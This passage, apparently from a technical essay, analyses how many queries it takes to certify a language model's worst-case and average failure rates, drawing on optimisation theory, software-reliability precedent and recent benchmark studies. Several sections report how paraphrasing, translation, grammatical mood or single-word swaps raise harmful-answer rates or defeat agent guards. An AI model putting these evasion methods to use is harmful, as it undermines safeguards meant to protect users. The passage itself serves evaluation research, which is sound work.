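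No method can guarantee a smaller error with fewer tests. Suppose she tests fewer than k^d prompts and finds p = 0 each time. At least one cell then has no tested prompt in its interior. p could be 0 everywhere, or it could be 0 outside that cell and rise inside it, from 0 at the walls to L/(2k) at the centre. The assumption allows this rise because its rate is exactly L. Her tests give the same results in both cases, but p\* is 0 in the first and L/(2k) in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least L/(4k) in one of them.

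We can tighten the bound by also placing bumps on the faces of the cube. If we center a bump at every point whose coordinates are multiples of 1/k, including 0 and 1, then (k + 1)^d bumps fit without overlap. A tester therefore gains nothing over the k^d grid until she can run (k + 1)^d tests. Choosing prompts at random helps little, because the hidden-prompt argument applies to bumps as it did to single prompts.

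These results are classical. Sukharev studied the optimal grids in the early 1970s, and Nemirovski and Yudin (1983) and Novak (1988) developed the general theory of how many evaluations such problems require. Bachoc and colleagues cite Nesterov's 2003 textbook for the result that plain grid search, which needs on the order of (L/error)^d evaluations, is optimal for the worst Lipschitz functions.

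If L = 1, an error of at most 0.1 requires k = 3, because k = 2 leaves an error of 0.125. The minimum number of tests is then 3^d. An error of at most 0.01 requires 25^d tests.

| Dimension d | Tests for error 0.1 | Tests for error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 6.2 × 10¹³⁹ |
| 384 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸³ | 6.4 × 10⁵³⁶ |

This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. A red team could finish in an afternoon with three dimensions, but with 384 it would need more tests than the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The assumption would therefore not reduce the number of tests needed to cover prompts of that length.

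The table also assumes that L = 1, which is generous. Under that assumption, p can go from 0 to 1 only between opposite faces of the cube, and a single test at the centre with p = 0 would prove that p\* is at most 0.5 in any dimension. The number of tests needed depends only on the ratio of L to the error, so the last column also applies to an error of 0.1 when L = 10.

Some models are cheaper to certify than the worst case, but safe models are not among them. Bachoc and colleagues calculated the cost for each individual function. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum and certify it to within ε is the integral, over the whole cube, of

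1/(p\* − p(x) + ε)^d.

Where p is far below p\*, a few tests are enough to rule out a higher peak nearby, so the region adds little to the integral. If p is constant, every region is at the maximum and the integral is as large as it can be. One evaluation finds the maximum of a constant function, but certifying it takes the full grid, because there could be a higher peak in any gap between tested points. A model that never fails has a constant p, so it is among the models that need the most tests to certify to a given accuracy.

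### Noisy answers and smoother models

A real query returns one verdict instead of the exact value of p(x), so the tester must also repeat prompts or average over nearby ones. Wang, Balakrishnan and Singh (2018), in *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations*, studied this version of the problem for Hölder functions of any smoothness α. For α up to 1, p must change by at most a constant times the distance raised to the power α, and α = 1 is the Lipschitz case. For α = 2, the slope of p must also change gradually.

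A rough calculation gives their rate. Within a cell of side h, the tester can pin down p to within about h^α if she has enough answers. An average of m answers is typically off by about 1/√m, so matching that precision takes about 1/h^(2α) queries per cell. There are 1/h^d cells, so n is about h^−(2α+d), and the error is about

n^(−α/(2α+d)).

Wang and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better on the worst functions, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. For these functions, finding the peak is as hard as mapping the whole function. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions takes about 10¹² queries if α = 1 and 10⁷ if α = 2. In 384 dimensions, the figures are 10³⁸⁶ and 10¹⁹⁴. This rate is for noise of constant size. Verdicts are less noisy for prompts that hardly ever fail, so each cell needs fewer repeats, but the number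 of cells stays the same.

The worst functions may not be typical, so Wang and colleagues also derived a local rate, which depends on the function being tested. (They looked for a minimum, but turning the function upside down makes it a maximum.) What makes a function easier is that its near-worst region shrinks quickly. Suppose that the prompts with p(x) within ε of p\* fill a share of the cube proportional to ε^β. The error then falls as

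n^(−α/(2α+d−αβ)).

The exponent β runs from 0 to d/α. When β = d/α, the rate is n^(−1/2) in any dimension, the same as for estimating a single average. This is the case, for example, when p is a smooth hill that curves away from its peak in every direction. The method works in rounds. It estimates p across the cube, discards regions clearly below the best one found, and spends the next round's queries on what remains. A passive tester, who keeps sampling the whole cube, gets only the slower rate, no matter how large β is.

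Adaptive testing can therefore help a lot when failure rates vary between prompts in a way that guides the search toward worse ones. For a model that never fails, every prompt has the same failure rate, so β is 0 and the faster formula reduces to the slower one.

### Counting in tokens

The same argument works for discrete tokens, without the cube, if the distance between two prompts is the number of tokens that someone would have to replace to turn one into the other. Suppose that replacing one token changes p by at most 0.02. If a test finds p = 0 for one prompt, then p is at most 0.1 for every prompt within five replacements of it.

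With 100,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are 15,504 ways to choose the five positions and about 10²⁵ ways to fill them, so each test covers about 1.6 × 10²⁹ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts. Even if no two tests covered the same prompt, the tester would need at least 6 × 10⁷⁰ tests to cover them all. To do it with a billion tests, each test would have to cover prompts that shared only two of its 20 tokens, which few people would call similar.

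If we excluded gibberish and assumed only ten sensible tokens at each position, the minimum would fall to about 10¹¹ tests. A service that answers a billion queries a day handles that many in a few months. Longer prompts would raise the minimum again.

Wu and colleagues apply the covering idea to distributions of prompts instead of single prompts. This requires no assumption about the model, because each verdict is between 0 and 1, so any model has nearly the same average failure rate under two distributions that overlap almost completely. A finite set of distributions can therefore represent an infinite family. The method fails for p\* because the worst case concerns distributions that put all their weight on a single prompt. Distributions on different single prompts don't overlap at all, so covering them would require testing every prompt.

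### Assumptions that avoid the exponent

The number of tests needed depends on how many features of a prompt affect p, which may be much smaller than d. Suppose p depends only on how harmful a request is, how directly the user asks and how much expertise the user claims. Then 27 exact tests would be enough for an error of 0.1 at L = 1, provided the tester could write a prompt with any combination of the three.

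Some evidence supports such a low effective dimension. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added harmful or neutral words to prompts and compared the internal activations of eight models just before each began its reply. Different harmful words shifted the activations in much the same direction. The size of the shift predicted how much more often the model refused, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.77 across the models. Pushing the activations along this direction raised or lowered the refusal rate accordingly. One feature accounts for a good deal of refusal behaviour, but the correlations are far enough from perfect that other features may matter a good deal too. Finding the direction also required white-box access. A black-box tester wouldn't know where a new prompt lay along it, so she couldn't tell which parts of its range she had left untested.

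Another option is to assume that p is additive, so that each token contributes a fixed amount to the failure probability whatever the other tokens are. A filter that adds up scores for forbidden words behaves this way. Under this assumption, a tester who could measure p exactly could start from one prompt, change one position at a time and add up the largest increases. With 20 positions and 100,000 tokens, this takes about two million tests instead of 10¹⁰⁰.

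The effect of a word on a language model depends on the words around it. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives a rough measure of this dependence, at least for internal activations. They swapped a neutral word for a harmful one, trying 24 such swaps in each of 96 prompts. If effects were additive, a given swap would shift the activations by the same amount in every prompt. By their breakdown, only about 45% of the squared size of the shift was independent of the prompt, and the rest varied with it.

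Sparse dependence is a weaker assumption, under which only s of the 20 positions affect p, though the tester doesn't know which. Each prompt tests one choice of tokens at every set of s positions, so about 10^(5s) well-chosen prompts can cover every choice at every set. For s = 2, that is about 10¹⁰ prompts, which a large developer could manage. A trigger of four tokens needs 10²⁰, the same number as in the hidden-prompt argument. For a language model, sparsity would mean that a couple of words decide whether it fails. Some jailbreaks may work like that, but those that depend on a long story or an elaborate role-play don't.

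The exponent also stops depending on dimension if smoothness increases in proportion to it. If α = d, the noisy rate becomes n^(−1/3), and an error of 0.1 takes about a thousand queries, ignoring constants. But those constants can grow exponentially with d, so the test may still be infeasible. If d is in the hundreds, the assumption also requires hundreds of successive derivatives of p to exist and stay within bounds, so that behaviour around one prompt largely determines behaviour far away. A model trained to refuse some requests and answer others that look much the same probably wouldn't meet this condition.

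Testing can succeed without any smoothness if the set of possible models is constrained enough. Parity functions are the simplest example. A parity function picks out some of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one of those bits flips the answer, so similar inputs can give opposite outputs. Wu and colleagues point out that simple random sampling can still certify such a function, because any parity function that ever returns 1 does so on exactly half of all inputs. If 1 means failure, 20 random tests would miss a faulty function about one time in a million.

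The guarantee weakens as the class of possible failure functions grows. Parity functions are polynomials of degree 1 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If a language model's failures followed a parity function, it could fail somewhere only by failing on half of all prompts, so a few random tests would probably find a failure. More generally, if a polynomial of degree r equals 1 where the model fails and 0 elsewhere, any model that fails at all fails on at least a share 2^(−r) of inputs. With r = 20, about three million random tests have a 95% chance of finding a failure if one exists. But a function that fails on exactly one string of 340 bits has degree 340, and the guaranteed share falls to 2^(−340).

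### Why black-box tests cannot confirm the assumption

A tester can't rely on measuring L to choose her grid, because tests can prove that L is large but not that it is small. If two prompts have different failure probabilities, L is at least that difference divided by the distance between the prompts. But p might change faster among prompts she hasn't tested, much as a clean result can't prove that p\* is small because an untested prompt might fail more often.

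A model with p = 0 everywhere has L = 0. Other models could each have a spike in a different tiny region, where p rises to 1 much faster than the claimed bound on L allows. The cube has room for any number of these regions, so by the earlier argument about certificates, a test with 95% confidence can certify a bound on L for the first model in at most 5% of runs.

A test of effective dimension can miss the same spikes, since a model may respond to one feature everywhere except in a region that nobody has tried. Parity is a partial exception, because Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed in the early 1990s that a few random checks can establish that a function agrees with some parity function on nearly all inputs. The prompt with the highest failure rate may still be among the remaining inputs.

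Optimisation theory treats these constants as given. Bachoc and colleagues assume that the tester knows an upper bound on L, and say their lower bound suggests that no certifying method could adapt to an unknown L. A cautious tester who assumes L = 10 for a model whose true constant is 1 must run as many tests as L = 10 requires. The method of Wang and colleagues adapts to β but requires α and a bound on the function's derivatives as inputs. They say that valid confidence intervals that adapt to either of these inputs are in general impossible without further assumptions.

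Choosing a better distance doesn't solve the problem. If we define the distance between x and y as |p(x) − p(y)|, then p is smooth with L = 1, but we would have to know p already to compute that distance. A distance based on meaning or shared words is easy to compute, but we don't know whether p is smooth with respect to it. Support for a bound on L has to come from something other than black-box queries, perhaps from the model's weights or from a deliberate change to the system, such as averaging its verdicts over random perturbations of the prompt.

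### How models respond to rewording

Experiments can show whether a small value of L is plausible, though they can't put an upper limit on it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 309 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each, with no attempt at a jailbreak. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version, using a sampling method that can measure very small probabilities. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

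Angell and colleagues picked one request at random as an example. It asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and they estimated the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B at about one in eight million. For the paraphrase "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?", the estimate was 0.28. The table gives the figures for this request in three models. It also shows the results of a check on 100 requests. For each request, they sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate, then counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

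| Model | p(x), original wording | p(x), worst of 25 paraphrases | Requests with a harmful answer, original | Requests with a harmful answer, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 17% | 64% |

If a paraphrase moves a prompt by 0.01 in the cube, the Llama result alone means L is at least 28. Certifying p\* to within 0.1 would then take 70^d exact tests, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ when d = 10.

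A large ratio between two prompts' probabilities can be consistent with a small Lipschitz constant L. For another request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, rewording raised Phi-4's probability p from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. That is a factor of 300 million, but a difference of only 0.0015. The increase matters to a developer who expects a million such requests, but it hardly matters to one who wants to know whether p\* exceeds 0.1.

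The paraphrases were also not always equivalent. One original request mentioned wanting to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the paraphrase left out the trick. Some of the variation may therefore reflect changes in what the user was asking for. The models in the table are small and date from 2024, so the numbers may not apply to the strongest current models.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, checked more carefully for chance variation. They put 370 harmful requests to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in five forms: the standard wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. The average rate of unsafe answers changed little between forms, and most of the statistically significant changes were decreases. But between 5% and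 13% of the requests that got a safe answer in the standard wording got an unsafe one in at least one other form. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the standard wording five times in two of the models, no request went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. They had set the models' randomness to its minimum, so each change from safe to unsafe between forms was probably a jump in p(x) from near 0 to near 1.

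Grammar alone can matter as much. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and conditional sentences, and tried each version ten times on 16 models. They counted a request as successful if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. The worst form raised the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. This rule magnifies differences, since a prompt with p(x) = 0.07 succeeds about half the time. The underlying changes in p may therefore be much smaller.

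Changing a single word can change whether a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that models wrongly refused and replaced one word with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across the eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Because the requests were harmless, the study shows how sensitive refusals are to wording but doesn't measure harmful answers.

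Identical text can produce different behaviour when it is divided into tokens differently. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split one token at a time in 20 sentences and measured how likely a language model then was to produce a given continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and the most damaging one made it 56 times less likely. Most splits had little effect, but a few changed the model's behaviour sharply, and L depends on the steepest change.

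Other studies have found much less sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its phrasing is unexpected. When a language model did the marking, scores varied far less. Rigid scoring may explain part of the older evidence, such as the 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). It explains the results on harmful answers less convincingly, because Angell, Zhou and Klerings and their colleagues used language models as judges.

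Two recent comparisons also found small average effects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' decisions on 285 questions with their decisions on checked paraphrases and found no statistically reliable shift. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), paraphrasing harmful requests in 44 languages raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0.2% to 0.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 9.3% to 11.2% for Olmo-3.1-32B. Olmo's average conceals larger changes that partly cancelled out, since the paraphrases were more successful at eliciting unsafe answers than the main wording in 4,554 combinations of request and language, and less successful in 2,603.

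*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found a similar pattern in guards, models that decide whether to block an AI agent's next action. Rewording the user's instruction in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a trivial change in spacing did. Translation had larger effects, concentrated in a few instructions. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that a specialised guard blocked from 12% to 92%. The steadiest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts even without the user's instruction, so its stability doesn't show that it treats similar instructions alike.

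Smoothness may also vary across the prompt space. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that those with higher average performance were also more stable under rewording. If the same is true of safety, a tester could use a coarser grid where the model behaves reliably, but she would need to know in advance where that is.

These studies make it hard to defend a small L for distances based on meaning or wording. They are compatible with a weaker assumption, that the model treats most rewordings of most requests similarly. Under that assumption, a tester can use one wording to represent many when estimating an average, but not when bounding p\*.

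## The case for certifying a failure rate under a stated distribution

A tester can bound the average failure rate, μ, by stating a distribution D in advance, drawing prompts from it at random and taking one answer to each. She doesn't have to assume that the model treats similar prompts alike. Supporters of this approach want tests to certify μ instead of p\*, because a finite number of queries can measure μ but not p\*.

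Wu and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires only independent draws from a single distribution and assumes nothing about the model. The tester draws prompt x with probability D(x), and the model's answer fails with probability p(x), so the overall chance of failure is μ, the mean of p(x) under D. A model that fails occasionally on every prompt and a model that always fails on a few prompts produce the same failure statistics if they have the same μ. The calculation doesn't depend on N, the number of possible prompts.

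### The rule of three

The chance that n independent queries all come back clean is (1 − μ)^n. After a clean result, the tester looks for the value of μ at which that chance would be 5%:

(1 − μ)^n = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3/n approximation holds because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − μ) is close to −μ when μ is small. If the true μ is above 3/n, a clean result has less than a 5% chance of occurring, so a tester who reports this bound after a clean test will be wrong at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out for medical researchers in 1983. With 3,000 clean queries, the tester can state with 95% confidence that μ is at most 0.1%.

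Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. If k of the n answers fail, the upper bound is the value U that satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if μ were U. When k = 0 it reduces to (1 − U)^n. The solution is also the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to bound the share of attacks that an automated guard misses. For 3,000 queries, the bound is 0.16% after one failure, 0.35% after five and 0.56% after ten.

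The tester has to set n before she starts, since stopping when the results look good would make the stated confidence too high. The bound applies only to the version tested, so if the developer repairs a failure found in the test, the new version needs its own test. If the judge catches only a share t of real failures, a clean result bounds tμ instead of μ, and the bound on μ rises from 3/n to 3/(nt), which is twice as high if the judge misses half of all failures.

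### What a bound on the average permits

A bound on μ also limits how many prompts can have a high failure probability. If a share s of prompts, weighted by D, have p(x) of at least c, those prompts alone contribute at least s × c to the average. Therefore

s ≤ μ/c,

which is Markov's inequality. After 3,000 clean queries, μ is at most 0.1%, so at most 0.2% of prompts fail half the time or more. At most 1% fail one time in ten or more, and at most 0.1% always fail. Forecasting how high p(x) goes among the rarest prompts takes a different method, which extrapolates from the tail.

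Repeating prompts would give the tester a weaker result. If she sent 1,500 prompts twice each, a prompt that fails half the time would produce at least one failure with probability 3/4. If she saw no failures, up to 0.27% of prompts could still fail half the time, compared with 0.2% if she used a new prompt for every query.

Even these small percentages can mean many failures when a service handles many queries. If a service answers a billion queries a day and its users' prompts follow D, a μ of 0.1% means a million failures a day. Up to two million of the queries could be prompts on which the model fails half the time. To certify that failures average no more than one a day, the tester must show that μ ≤ 10⁻⁹, which takes about three billion test queries without a failure, or three days' traffic. In general, she has to test about three times as many queries as the service receives in the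 period over which she will tolerate one expected failure.

A judge would also have to grade those three billion answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, someone would have to check about three million false alarms.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. In the comparison of two hypotheses described earlier, call the higher rate of harm h and the lower one rh. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

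Λ = [(1 − h)/(1 − rh)]^n ≈ e^(−nh(1−r)).

Kaur mostly uses r = ½, reasoning that a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. The table shows Kaur's results, converted to odds, for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark of harmful requests.

| Higher rate h | Clean result | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
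| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 1.003 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.99 to 1 for the higher rate |

In every row, replacing one clean answer with a failure moves the odds by a factor of about 2 towards the higher rate, because a failure is twice as likely under that rate. The two results are equally strong when the clean result shifts the odds by √2. This happens at

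h = ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)),

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.0007% for 100,000. Above this crossing point the clean result is the stronger evidence, and below it the single failure is.

This finding gives clean results less of an advantage than it seems to. When h is 1%, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures under the higher rate and between two and three under the lower. A single failure is fewer than expected under either rate, so it also favours the lower one. Kaur notes that a single failure favours the lower rate whenever h is more than twice the crossing point. With 520 prompts, a clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when h is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur treats whether the model can produce a harmful output at all as a separate question, where the asymmetry between a found failure and a clean result still holds.

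To reduce the odds by a factor F, the tester needs about ln F/(h(1 − r)) clean queries. Kaur solves this formula for h to find what a given number of queries can show. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts and r = ½, a clean result can halve the odds only when h is above 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 72,000, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge flags more answers, which raises h and may bring a category above that threshold. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm falls below it, since the true rates for help with chemical or biological weapons are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

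The factor F should depend on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, F has to be 100. The tester then needs 915 clean queries when h is 1%, and 92,097 when h is 0.01%.

Kaur's boundary concerns distinguishing a low failure rate from one half its size, which a developer may not need to do. If she runs 100,000 queries without a failure, her 95% upper bound on the rate is three in 100,000, whatever the true rate is. If she can accept any rate below one in 10,000, 30,000 such queries are enough. The boundary matters to developers who can't tolerate even a rate of one in 100,000.

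Kaur calls the derivation and the mathematics elementary and claims no mathematical novelty. The results are a special case of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's. Kaur does claim that the consequence for designing evaluations is new, including a boundary that a developer can compute before running the test.

### What benchmarks of the current size can support

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements, starting with statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference between two models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). It is 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. If the higher failure rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough.

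The second comparison measured false certification, the chance that a model with a given failure rate produces no failures in the test. At a true rate of 0.1%, this chance was 73.1% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% for AdvBench. Keeping it below 5% would require about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the suites have at least that many.

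Kaur's audit applies the same assumed failure rates to every suite and uses only the number of prompts in each. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges both points and defends the comparison because developers cite all eight suites in support of similar claims about deployment.

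The table below gives the number of clean, independent queries that Kaur requires for each kind of claim, with r = ½.

| Claim | h = 1% | h = 0.1% | h = 0.01% | h = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% upper bound on the rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
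| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Possible with 100,000 queries? | yes | yes | yes | no |

A suite of 2,100 prompts can support every claim in the first column. At a rate of 0.1% it supports only the upper bound and the shift by a factor of 2, and at lower rates it supports only the upper bound. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 queries, a developer who saw no harmful outputs on AdvBench should therefore report that the rate is at most one in 174, not just that she saw none.

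### Prompts that come in families

All these numbers assume independent draws, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little evidence. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling. If prompts come in families of m and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as

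n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153. If the versions in each family always gave the same result, only the number of families would count. A clean result on 52 families of ten would then bound μ at 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

The corrected number is an approximation and usually not a whole number, so Kaur advises against putting it into the Clopper–Pearson formula. A tester should report the exact bound for the actual counts and a second bound from a model that represents the correlation directly.

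Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent draws, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses, the observed failure rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The published numbers don't determine this rate, which is the one that matters for deployment because users receive responses.

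### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system whose probability of failure must be no more than 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

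The difficulty comes from how often the system runs. A flight-control program may process ten inputs a second, and each input is a chance to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing, at a tenth of a second per test, could show that a program receiving only one input a month meets the same requirement. A language model that answers a billion queries a day is much closer to the flight-control program.

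Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value as equally likely, the probability that the program survives a further t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

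An observer who has seen a system run for t₀ hours without failure should therefore give even odds that it will run for another t₀ hours. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, she must first observe a billion of them. By the same reasoning, after n clean answers, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean queries, the odds are even for the next 3,000, which a service with a billion queries a day answers in about a quarter of a second.

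An observer can do better by starting with a strong belief in the program. But if she wants to expect a million hours without failure and can test for only a thousand, Littlewood and Strigini show that she essentially has to believe in the million hours before she starts. They warn that the test inputs must be statistically representative of actual use, and that results from one environment don't carry over to another. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without failures.

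One response was to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power stations that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure can support that figure. Any further safety had to come from separate protection.

In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini found their basic message still valid. They denied having set a universal numerical limit, since what a test can support depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but this made testers rely more on the equipment that ran the tests and on the oracle, the component that decides whether each output is correct (for a language model, the judge).

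### Multiplying small rates

Testing safeguards separately does not show that combining them gives a very low failure rate, because they may fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli examined this problem for programs written in three versions by separate teams, with a majority vote deciding the output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, failures coincided far more often than they would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team.

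The same caution applies to a language model behind a filter. If the model fails on one query in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if the filter catches this model's failures as reliably as it caught the answers used to test it. Checking the combined rate directly requires running about three million queries through the whole system without a failure.

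Evaluators of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, may divide a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources, into milestones and start the agent several times at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what evaluators can conclude if every attempt fails. With four milestones and ten failed attempts at each, they can state with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, if every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts.

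Both numbers assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is no higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the test does not check it. A bound on the average chance isn't enough. For example, suppose an agent passes every milestone in 1% of campaigns and none in the rest. Each milestone, tested from a fresh start, has a 1% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 1 in 10,000, but the agent passes both in 1 campaign in 100.

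### Many distributions at once

The certificate for μ applies to one distribution, but a model may have many groups of users whose prompts follow different distributions. Wu and colleagues asked how many queries it takes to estimate the average failure rate under each of m distributions, D₁ to D_m, to within ε. If the distributions have no prompts in common, the number is of order m/ε², as it was for separate prompts. If they overlap, the same queries can be used to estimate all m rates.

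The tester draws every prompt from a single distribution q, chosen to cover all the others. To estimate the average for Dᵢ, she multiplies each verdict by the weight Dᵢ(x)/q(x), which corrects for prompts that q selects too often or too rarely. The mean of the weighted verdicts is exactly the failure rate under Dᵢ. Their variance is at most the mean of the squared weight, which equals 1 + χ²(Dᵢ‖q), where

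χ²(Dᵢ‖q) = the mean under q of (Dᵢ(x)/q(x) − 1)².

The divergence between Dᵢ and q is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The tester chooses q to make the largest of the m divergences as small as possible, and Wu and colleagues call that smallest value the χ²-radius, V.

Since a few prompts with very large weights could distort an ordinary average, the tester uses a median of means. She splits the queries into blocks, averages the weighted verdicts in each block and takes the median of the averages. If each block has at least 8(1 + V)/ε² queries, its average is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/8. The median can be that far off only if about half the blocks are, and this becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of blocks grows. Using on the order of log(m/δ) blocks makes all m estimates accurate together with probability 1 − δ. The total is of order

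(1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε².

For example, suppose a tester wants to cover 1,000 groups of users, each of which draws its prompts evenly from its own half of a common pool. If q is uniform over the pool, every weight is 0 or 2, and V is at most 1. Because the weights are small, an ordinary average works. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 212,000 queries are enough to estimate all 1,000 rates to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Testing each group separately to the same standard would take about 53 million queries.

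The dependence on V is hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues prove that a tester who draws independently from q needs at least on the order of (1 + V)/ε² queries, provided that no weight exceeds a constant times S/ε, where S is the largest mean squared weight across the distributions. They extend the result to adaptive testers under a similar condition. They also show that the factor log m is sometimes necessary, even when V is at most 1.

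The condition on the weights excludes cases in which V overstates the difficulty. Suppose Dᵢ matches q except in one region, which has probability 0.001 under Dᵢ and one in a billion under q. That region alone makes χ²(Dᵢ‖q) about 1,000. But it can change the failure rate under Dᵢ by at most 0.001, so a tester who wants an error below 0.01 can ignore it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether some version of the lower bound holds without the condition.

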